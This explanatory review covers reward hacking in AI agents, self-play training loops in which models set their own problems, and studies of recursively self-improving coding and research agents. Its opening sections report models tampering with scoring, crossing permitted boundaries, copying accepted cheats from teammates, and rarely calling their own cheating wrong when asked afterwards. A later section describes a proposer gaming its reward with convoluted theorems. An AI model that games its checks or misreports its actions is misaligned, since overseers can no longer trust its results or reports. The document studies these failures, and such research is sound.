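The exact motive is harder to establish. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could just as plausibly produce several motives close to reward-seeking, with different risks. For example, a model determined to complete its assigned task by any means might attack the same systems as one that wanted a high score. Written reasoning doesn't settle the question of motive either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit written rationale, which often presented the cheat as a legitimate way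 to solve the problem.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly try to please the grader as an end in itself. A model that learns to behave well because graders prefer it might not behave well in settings with no clear grader. Qi and colleagues' model did appear well behaved in such settings, so the concern remains a hypothesis.

#### Cheating can spread without training

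A model can also learn to cheat during a task, without any change to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, each a separate copy of a model working on a task. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% also cheated.

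Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

This is in-context adaptation, but towards behaviour that whoever set the task did not want. Most agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat too, so their later cheating may have come partly from repeating their own behaviour.

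### How often current models cheat

Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. It counts tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%.

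Some of the strongest public models are among those that cheat least, so skill at earning reward doesn't have to bring more cheating. We can't tell from the rates why the models differ, because developers use different training data, graders and safeguards. Google's models alone have cheating rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that these choices matter a lot.

A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. It didn't prompt the models to cheat, and it used another language model to search records of their actions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When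 the testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

These findings don't contradict Gray Swan's, because a model that cheats only occasionally still counts as having cheated. AISI warns that its search may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. Standard behavioural tests can also miss broader misalignment. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from such tests that their model was misaligned, even though it joined in every simulated attack they gave it the chance to make.

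## Can a learner keep improving on problems it sets itself?

A learner that sets its own problems can improve for longer than one that trains on a fixed set, but most such learners have stalled or got worse within a few rounds. Those that kept improving longest had outside guidance, such as a reliable check on their answers or a set of hard problems to work towards.

A fixed set of problems eventually stops being useful, because the learner ends up solving some almost every time and others never. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 mathematical theorems written in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. With the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried, the model made 4 million attempts, about 1,200 per theorem, and never proved 1,346 of the theorems.

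### Self-play in games

In board games, a learner can create new problems by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) this way. Its opponent improved whenever it did, which kept the games moderately difficult, the level at which a learner improves most. The rules also determined the winner, however strong the players became.

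In self-play, a player can improve without earning more reward. A player that faces an equal copy of itself wins as often as it loses throughout training, so its average reward stays flat even if it goes from beginner to champion.

Mathematics has no such opponent, so something has to write new problems as the learner improves. In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) point out the further difficulty that a new problem comes without an answer key.

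### How a language model sets its own problems

In proposer-solver training, one model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) tries to solve them. Both usually start as copies of the same language model, and sometimes a single model plays both roles. Two systems from 2025, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, get their answer keys in different ways.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe a round of R-Zero as follows:

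1. The proposer writes a batch of questions from a fixed prompt.
2. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key.
3. The proposer earns a reward based on how many of the answers agree with the key, and GRPO updates it.
4. The updated proposer writes more questions. The system keeps those of middling difficulty, and the solver trains on them with GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for any other.

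If a is the share of answers that agree with the key, the proposer's reward is:

1 − 2|a − ½|

With ten answers, the reward is 1 if five agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten agree. The system then subtracts a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch, to discourage the proposer from repeating the same good question.

This process never checks whether the answer key is right. Suppose the solver answers "What is 17 × 24?" ten times, writing 398 five times, 408 (the correct answer) three times and other numbers twice. The key becomes 398, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. The proposer also earns the full reward for this question, because exactly half of the answers match the key. It earns the most for questions that split the solver's answers, and the most common answer to those questions is unreliable.

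Absolute Zero avoids this problem by setting tasks about short computer programs, which a computer can run to get the answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, describe its three kinds of task. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, they might be:

- Deduction: given the program and the input 5, find the output.
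- Abduction: given the program and the output 11, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given several inputs and their outputs, write the program.

### Why these loops stall

Both systems can produce useful gains at first. When Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with R-Zero, its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 48.9%.

The gains are much smaller for models that have already had extensive post-training. Kwan and colleagues tried R-Zero and Absolute Zero on two models tuned to follow instructions and two trained for reasoning. The instruction models' overall average across mathematics and general reasoning rose by at most 0.87 points. On mathematics alone, the largest gain was 1.59 points. The reasoning models mostly got worse, by up to 1.93 points.

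Longer training can also undo the early gains. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested saved copies of the solver on 500 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

In the RLVR runs described earlier, pass@1 usually rose while coverage fell. Here both fell after round 4, and the solver had about half as many ways of reaching a correct answer as before. Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise and decline in all six self-training methods they tested. One of these, Absolute Zero, has a reliable answer key, so having one isn't enough to prevent the decline.

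#### Running out of things to learn

One explanation is that the loop keeps producing data, but little of it is new to the learner. Liu and colleagues call the useful part of the data learnable information. A page of random digits has none, because training on it doesn't improve the model's predictions of the digits. A page that repeats one sentence has very little, because the model predicts it well almost immediately. Learnable information is highest when the data contain patterns that the model can learn, but only after some training.

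Researchers estimate how much learnable information a set of problems contains by adding up how badly a model predicts each token when it first encounters it, then subtracting how badly it predicts the same tokens after training. In small experiments with Absolute Zero's tasks, induction problems contained much more learnable information than the other two kinds. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated instead of growing.

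Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, called learnable information gain. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then measure how much worse it predicts those from the next round. If its average loss is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. A gain near zero means the new round is much like the last.

In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping each method after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than one percentage point below the accuracy of the best copy saved during training.

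This makes the measure a useful warning, but stopping early only preserves the improvement already made. Wang and colleagues got further improvement by adding outside problems similar to those the solver got wrong, which raised their own method's average mathematics score by another 2.1 points. The measure could miss some failures. Text can be hard to predict because it is needlessly complicated, so a proposer that wrote ever stranger problems might keep the gain high without teaching the solver anything useful.

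#### Rewarding new kinds of problem

Kwan and colleagues designed OpenSIR to address repetition. A single model writes and solves the problems, starting from "What is 1+1?" Every valid problem it writes goes into a pool. A new problem earns a higher reward if it differs greatly in meaning from the closest problem in the pool, if it needs a long solution, and if the solver's answers agree neither too much nor too little. The most common answer still serves as the answer key.

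OpenSIR raised the overall averages of the same four models by 3.4 to 4.3 points. The smallest model's mathematics score rose from 25.6% to 29.6%, compared with 28.3% at best after ordinary GRPO on more than 7,000 human-written problems. The reward for variety nearly doubled the range of mathematical concepts in the problems. Without the reward for middling agreement, the model wrote harder problems that increasingly made no sense.

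This is good evidence that variety helps, especially for models that have already learned most of what they can from standard problem sets. But the gains came from a limited amount of training, so they don't show that the loop would avoid a later decline.

### When the proposer games its reward

A proposer whose reward depends on the solver's success rate gets no extra reward for writing problems worth solving. This may do little harm in short runs. But Bailey and colleagues ran their loop for more than 200 rounds and found that the proposer learned to write convoluted theorems that were the right difficulty but didn't help the solver with anything else.

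Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third copy of the model, the Guide, to judge the proposer's work. In each round, the proposer writes a simpler theorem for each target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, one that might help with the target. The solver attempts each target and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.

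The proposer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by a score from the Guide. The difficulty score is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but it is zero for theorems the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide awards up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, which gives a difficulty score of 0.75. If the Guide gives the theorem 4 points for relevance and full marks for the rest, its score is 7, and the reward is the product of the two scores, 5.25. If the theorem's conclusion is a jumble of unrelated claims, the Guide's score is automatically zero, which makes the reward zero.

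Without the Guide, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The proposer was now producing far more theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved fewer of the target theorems than it did with the Guide.

#### What kept the loop going

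Bailey and colleagues measured progress by the share of target theorems that the solver had proved at least once. They fitted this share with the same S-shaped formula that Khatri and colleagues used for long training runs. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Fits to random halves of the data varied by about 1.1 points, so this difference is small.

Showing the proposer the unproved targets seems to have mattered more. When the proposer saw no targets and had no Guide, its theorems were difficult but useless, and the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The solver did much better when the proposer saw the targets, even without the Guide.

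The proposer also had to keep learning. In one version, the researchers never updated the proposer, and the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write. This version still beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the supply of useful theorems shrank as training went on.

The loop can also stop if the solver's attempts at each problem become too similar. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, it became almost deterministic. It proved most theorems either every time or never, so the proposer received almost no reward and couldn't learn. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

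The full method reached a ceiling 7% higher than the best ordinary method's. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary method had never proved. That comparison somewhat favors self-play, because self-play had 8 million attempts instead of 4 million and because a second run of the ordinary method would probably have proved a few of those theorems by luck.

Bailey and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. By then, the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on them throughout. The result shows that a small model can improve a lot by practicing particular problems, but not that it had become better than the larger model at mathematics in general.

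### Rewarding a proposer for the solver's progress

The solver's success rate and the Guide's score indirectly measure whether a problem is worth practising. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAR, a method that measures this directly. SOAR lets a student model practise on a set of problems and rewards the teacher that wrote them according to how much the student improves.

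Both roles start as copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers collected competition mathematics problems that this model had failed in all 128 attempts, and set half of them aside for testing. The teacher never sees any of these hard problems. One step of its training works like this:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions, with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the student trains for ten updates.
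3. The system tests each trained student on 64 of the hard problems, and the teacher's reward is the gain in accuracy over the untrained student.
4. The student returns to its earlier state. If the teacher's recent rewards average more than 0.01, the best trained student becomes the new starting point.

If the student solves one of the 64 hard problems before practising and three afterwards, the teacher's reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. The teacher can't earn reward just by writing strange problems of the right difficulty, because only progress on real problems counts.

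Training directly on the hard problems barely helped, as the earlier results on zero reward suggest. With the teacher's questions, the student's pass@1 was four times as high on held-out hard problems from one collection and twice as high on those from another. The baseline success rates were very low, so the student may still have failed most of the problems.

The questions were useful even though most of the teacher's answers to them were wrong. Sundaram and colleagues found that a question's clarity and structure mattered more than whether its answer was correct. The teacher could also write useful questions for problems it couldn't solve itself. For example, a model that can't solve a hard calculus problem might still be able to write easy exercises on the rule needed to solve it.

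The main drawback of SOAR is the amount of computation it needs. If the teacher writes four sets of questions and four students train on each, a single update to the teacher takes 16 short training runs. Over the 200 steps that Sundaram and colleagues allowed, that would be 3,200 runs. The reward is also coarse, since one extra solved problem changes it by about 0.016, which is more than the average reward needed to replace the student. *GASP* (2026), which describes another self-play method, warns that the reward can be sparse or noisy when the hard problems are extremely hard.

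Estimating the student's progress without training it takes less compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) notes that two problems with the same success rate can exercise different skills, so a reward based on success rate doesn't show which is more useful. It instead compares gradients, rewarding the proposer more if learning from its problem would push the student's weights in the same direction as learning from a set of reference solutions.

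SOAR shows that a learner can get itself unstuck, but not that it can keep improving indefinitely. The student moved to a new starting point at most four times, and the best students had trained on no more than 256 of the teacher's questions.

### When can the set of solvable problems keep growing?

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that a loop of this kind can keep growing under certain conditions. They represent mathematics as a network of theorems. A prover, their name for the solver, "knows" a theorem if its probability of proving that theorem is at least p. Two theorems are neighbours only if every possible prover's success rates on them differ by at most p/2. With p = 0.5, a prover that knows a theorem can therefore prove each neighbouring theorem at least a quarter of the time.

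Each round of the loop has three stages:

1. The prover trains on the current theorems until it knows all but a small share of them, called the training error.
2. The proposer moves from each theorem to a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. The system keeps the new theorem if the prover's success rate on it is at least p/2, records a correct proof, and uses the theorems it has kept for the next round.

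Chen and Li prove that the number of known theorems grows exponentially if the network is well connected and the training error is small enough. The network is well connected if every finite group of theorems has plenty of links to theorems outside it. If at least a fifth of the links from every such group lead outside, the training error has to be below 2%. With an error of 1%, the number of known theorems grows by at least about 2% a round, so it doubles in about 34 rounds or fewer.

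The proof assumes an unlimited supply of theorems, a proof checker that makes no mistakes, and a proposer that can always find a theorem's neighbours. It also assumes that the theorems are well connected, which a long chain of theorems wouldn't be, because a stretch of 1,000 theorems in the chain has only two links leading out, one at each end.

A prover could also keep adding to the theorems it knows without learning any new mathematics, for example by learning endless sums such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of something the prover knows, which gives more credit for knowledge spread across different areas. They describe a proposer that favours neighbouring theorems that lead to new areas, and prove that it spreads out faster than a random proposer in some networks made of tight clusters.

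#### Why a little memory helps

Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, asks how much training error the loop can tolerate in a model where the prover may forget anything it isn't currently training on. The analysis uses a branching network in which three paths meet at every junction, with L steps along each path between junctions.

A proposer that chooses its next step at random often doubles back, so it takes about L² rounds to reach the end of a road of length L, and the prover can forget a lot in that time. A proposer that remembers only the previous problem, and never goes straight back to it, takes L rounds.

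The second proposer's limit depends on the share of current problems the prover loses in each round. If that share is ε, a share (1 − ε)^L of the problems remains at the end of a road of L steps. The road then splits in two, which doubles the number of problems, so the loop keeps growing if 2(1 − ε)^L is greater than 1. This table gives the limits for roads of ten steps.

| Proposer | Always grows if the error is below | Can stall if the error is above |
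|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, staying put half the time | 0.016% | 0.17% |
| Remembers the previous problem | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Mixing older problems into the training data helps much more when the proposer has this memory. If half of the training data is older problems, the loop with memory tolerates an error of at least 50% on roads of any length. The loop with the random proposer can still stall at an error of about 0.18% on ten-step roads, whatever the share of older problems.

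Jiang also proves that the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/L² for a wide class of proposers without memory, including simplified versions of R-Zero and Absolute Zero. However, the constant is so large that this result rules nothing out unless the roads have several quadrillion steps. The analysis is also for the worst case, in which the prover forgets whatever harms the loop most. Real models forget old problems too, but in a less harmful pattern. The theory explains why memory could help but doesn't estimate how much it would help a language model.

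### What longer-lasting loops have in common

The most successful loops have a reliable check somewhere, though not always on every answer. AlphaZero used the rules of the game, and Bailey and colleagues used the proof checker Lean. SOAR worked despite wrong answer keys because it scored the teacher by how well the student did on real problems with known answers. OpenSIR did well without any outside check, so a short period of improvement may not require one. R-Zero's decline suggests that a check matters more as training continues.

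The proposer also has to keep writing useful problems as the solver improves. In experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a proposer that never learned ran out of useful problems, and one rewarded only for difficulty wrote bad ones. The researchers used hard target problems to guide the proposer. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) goes further and aims the whole loop at a single target problem. It also keeps a history of earlier problems and returns to those the solver now gets right only some of the time.

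The solver's attempts must stay varied enough to include both successes and failures. Liu and colleagues argue that the solver will also need a regular supply of outside information and more capacity, through a larger network or more computation per problem. Both proposals are plausible, but the experiments measured the information in the training data and didn't test whether a loop with both would keep improving for longer.

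Even the longest of these language-model runs was slowing down. Bailey and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and never trained the Guide. They expect the Guide would also have to learn before the loop could solve the hardest problems. The fitted ceiling of 67.1% is weak evidence of a real limit, because the formula always has a ceiling. Some of the remaining theorems may also be impossible to prove, because software translated them into Lean and the researchers could filter out only some of its mistakes.

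## Is a better problem solver also better at improving itself?

Systems that score higher on ordinary tasks tend to have somewhat better successors, but the link is weak and may partly reflect something other than skill at making improvements. The most direct test is to give two systems the same program to improve and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Researchers have rarely run this test, and the results are mixed.

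The self-play loops in the previous section changed the model's weights and its supply of problems, but people wrote the procedure for making those changes. The improver claim is about systems that also change this procedure, such as a program that rewrites the code it uses to rewrite programs.

### Rewarding an agent for designing agents

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, a reply to *Reward is enough*, Samuel Alexander asks whether any environment could reward an agent for designing reinforcement learners. People can design them, so an AI with every human ability must be able to as well. To count as designing one, the agent has to write another agent's code. Updating its own weights isn't enough, just as someone who reads a book hasn't designed a new person.

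Alexander sketches an environment that would reward this directly:

1. The environment picks a random number and gives the parent agent exactly that many keystrokes.
2. The parent writes the code for a child agent, along with a proof that the code really defines an agent.
3. The environment scores the child and gives the parent that score as its reward, or −1 if there is no valid child.

The fixed number of keystrokes stops the parent from writing many trivial children. Suppose a trivial child scores 1 and takes 10 keystrokes to write, while the best possible child scores 2 and takes 100. If the parent could submit whenever it liked, it could use 100 keystrokes to earn 10 from ten trivial children instead of 2 from the best one.

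Deciding how to score a child is harder. The best-known measure of an agent's general ability, Legg-Hutter universal intelligence, cannot be computed exactly. Computable approximations exist, but Alexander isn't sure they capture what Silver and colleagues mean by a powerful agent.

A child's own performance may also be the wrong thing to score. Alexander considers the objection that evolution has already produced human intelligence through something like reward. He replies that no simple reward, such as one point per offspring, captures an organism's fitness. A mutation might make animals more fertile but less able to survive heat. The mutant's descendants could multiply for many generations and then all die in one heatwave. An organism's fitness depends on the fitness of its children, which depends on the fitness of theirs, and Alexander doubts that anyone could turn this into a single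 number.

The same problem arises with programs that write programs. A program with a mediocre score today may lead to much better programs than a high-scoring one, which may lead to no further improvement.

### The Gödel machine

In theory, a system can avoid this problem if it values each change by all its consequences. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that acts in the world while searching for proofs about its own code. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now will lead to more expected reward over the rest of its lifetime than leaving the code alone.

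The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better change later. Suppose the machine would earn 80 if its code never changed, but 100 if it kept searching and made a good change next week. It would then reject a rewrite today that would earn 90, even though that rewrite is better than the current code.

This rule needs no separate score for skill at self-improvement, because a rewrite that leads to better rewrites earns more reward in the long run. But Schmidhuber points out that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. Such a proof is unlikely for most practical changes, such as adding a new testing tool, which might help one programming agent and confuse another.

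### Treating self-improvement as a coding task

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with experiments. Each of its agents consists of a language model and the code that gives the model instructions and tools, called a harness or scaffold. The agents rewrite the harness, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The method rests on the premise that an agent that modifies its own code is doing a coding task. If it gets better at coding in general, it should also get better at modifying itself, so a coding benchmark should measure both skills. Each round works like this:

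1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent looks at records of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The resulting child takes the benchmark. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent solved 20.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, which involves changing existing software projects, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added fairly ordinary features, such as viewing a file by line numbers, replacing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

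The gains also appeared with a different language model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the SWE-bench agents, the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

#### Did the agents become better improvers?

These scores show that the later agents were better at coding. To test whether they were also better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications. Its scores improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full method ended with higher scores on both benchmarks.

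This supports the premise, though not conclusively. The two runs soon contained different agents, so their later modifications started from different code. If the code in the full method's run was easier to improve, that run would have done better even if its agents were no more skilled at improving code.

Another result suggests that an agent's benchmark score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that threw away every child that did worse than its parent would have lost this line of descent. A version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse than the full method.

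### Judging agents by their descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent's score predicts the success of its descendants. It calls an agent and all its descendants a clade, and defines the agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends.

Suppose a search has produced two families of agents, and each agent has attempted 20 tasks.

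| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 solved | 8 solved |
| Child | 9 solved | 10 solved |
| Grandchild | 10 solved | 13 solved |
| Best score in the family | 50% | 65% |
| Share of all tasks solved | 48% | 52% |

A search guided by the founders' scores would favour founder A, which has the higher score. But family B has produced the better agent and may well be the better place to look for the next one.

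Nobody can observe clade metaproductivity before the search ends, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the share of all tasks that the family has solved so far (the last row of the table). It usually expands families with a high share, but sometimes tries others, especially when it has few results for them. Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of clade metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions under simplified conditions, where only the final agent's score matters and proofs use no resources.

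#### How well scores predicted success

To check these guides, Wang and colleagues compared each agent's estimated promise with the best score among its descendants in completed searches. They did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, for an earlier method called SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) and for their own method. The table gives the correlations, weighted toward estimates based on more test results. The SWE-bench figures come from a set of 60 tasks.

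| Method and its guide | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own performance | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, agent's own performance | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, whole family's performance | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own performance therefore explained only about 7% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' success. The family's record was a much better predictor by this measure. When every agent counts equally, its advantage on SWE-bench is small, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for the older predictors. On Polyglot, its correlation is 0.87, still far higher than theirs.

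The comparison favours the family's record in one respect, because the record includes the results of some descendants. Wang and colleagues removed the branch that contained the best descendant, so the estimate didn't include the result it was meant to predict. But the record has no such advantage for a new agent, which has no descendants yet.

The weak correlations also don't prove that solving problems and making improvements are separate skills. The score of an agent that solves half of 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and this much noise would weaken any correlation. The two activities also used different language models. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications, while the smaller GPT-5 mini was used to attempt the benchmark tasks, so the scores partly reflect how well each agent's code suited the smaller model.

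A child agent starts with its parent's code, so a good problem solver will tend to have high-scoring descendants even if it is poor at making improvements. This head start probably explains some of the positive correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' scores. Clade metaproductivity, which is based on descendants' scores, is useful for choosing which agent to expand, but it reflects both the quality of an agent's code and the agent's skill at changing code.

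#### Accuracy and cost

Each method started from the same agent and could make up to 800 test attempts.

| Method | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The saving in computing time is much larger, but it came partly from running tests and modifications in parallel.

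A longer search on all 500 tasks in the benchmark raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the final agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%. The second comparison is better evidence that the search produced a better coding agent. These scores don't measure whether the final agent is also better at improving itself.

### Testing two improvers from the same start

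Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a way to answer this question, which they call a swap test. The experimenter gives an earlier and a later improver identical copies of a starting system and the same budget. Each improver produces a successor, and the experimenter compares the successors on tasks not used to make them.

An ordinary run can't replace this test, however long it lasts, if each improver works only on its own generation's system. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score 0. Any improver would raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8, perhaps because the second needs only a small repair. If the earlier improver works on the first system and the later improver works on the second, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good.

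Shrinking gains can also be mistaken for a sign that the improver is getting worse. An improver may get better while its gains shrink, because the system it works on is approaching its maximum score.

#### How often researchers run the test

Chen and colleagues searched for papers up to October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system's improvements help it make further improvements. They found 114 studies that had run such a loop. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursively self-improving, and 26 of the 90 claimed to have produced a better improver. The table shows the evidence those 26 gave for this claim.

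| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with a matched budget | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated matching budget | 3 |
| Run with a changing improver against run with a fixed one | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The seven studies in the third row used the same kind of control as the Darwin Gödel Machine. This control tests whether letting the improver change over a run helps, but not whether a later improver would beat an earlier one on the same starting system.

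Of the 23 studies with a comparison, 22 found that the new process did better. But researchers may be less likely to claim a better improver, or to publish at all, when the new process does no better. The search also missed studies of similar systems that don't use the phrase. An AI assistant did much of the audit's initial coding and made many errors. A separate coder checked the improver comparisons without seeing the assistant's answers, so the count of four is more reliable than many of the audit's other figures.

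#### A positive result

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the four matched tests. Its system can change a model's training data, weights or harness. One agent chooses which of these to change next, and a higher-level agent revises the rule for choosing.

According to the audit, the researchers made two copies of one released system and gave one to the original improver and the other to the updated improver. With the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, nearly 50% more. This is direct evidence that an improver can get better through its own loop, but it covers only one update. The system's experiments were also limited to programming and science problems with answers that a computer can check.

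#### A result that depends on the language model

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) got mixed results in another of the matched tests. Their first improver was a short program that prompts a language model for several better versions of some code and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran it on its own code. They scored each new improver by the average quality of the solutions it produced for a practice task.

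The task was to predict whether certain hidden bits in a string contain an odd number of ones, given examples with some wrong labels. Each generation of improver started from the same simple solution and worked on new instances of the task. The average score rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%.

GPT-3.5 started with the higher score, 65% against 61% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 was better at improving its own improver. Zelikman and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lower start mainly to ambitious solutions that ran out of time. The first scores were a poor guide to self-improvement because GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's longer, more fragile code.

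One of GPT-4's improvers also beat the original on five tasks it hadn't practised. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, its average score was 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the scores were much closer, at 22.1% and 20.6%. This is good evidence that the new improver was better at improving solutions to puzzles, but it doesn't show that it was better at writing improvers. Zelikman and colleagues note that a program can get better at one without getting better at the other.

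### AI agents that do AI research

The same question matters for AI research, where agents already help with tasks such as training models and speeding them up. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent.

The research agent receives code and tries to raise the code's score within a fixed budget. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, solving programming-contest problems and improving other agents' harnesses. A second agent rewrites the research agent's own code and keeps the new version if it scores higher on hidden tests. The underlying language models never change.

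In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the research agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent did at least as well as the staff's. One useful change kept the language model's prompts short, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

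The staff's agent did the rewriting, so the eight days of automated work depended on the two years of human work and did not replace it.

The seven accepted rewrites are also weaker evidence of real improvement than they seem. Chen and colleagues calculate that if no rewrite were a real improvement and scores varied only by chance, a loop that tried 99 rewrites would accept 4.2 on average. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run and two and four in the other two runs, an average of 4.3. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because a lucky score on the selection tasks wouldn't carry over to them.

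#### Was the new agent a better researcher of agents?

Srikanth and colleagues then ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps did the rewriting in one experiment, and the staff's agent did it in a parallel experiment. Both experiments started from the same research agent and consisted of three runs of 50 steps.

The average final scores were 0.780 with the new agent and 0.782 with the staff's agent. The new agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the staff's agent after about 40, but individual runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion from this difference either.

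The new agent had scored at least as well as the staff's agent on two of the outside benchmarks, but it wasn't detectably better at improving agents. With only three runs on each side, the experiment could have missed a real difference. It also didn't include the simple agent that the search started from. The new agent might be much better at improving agents than that ancestor, even if it only equals the staff's agent, which people had spent two years developing.

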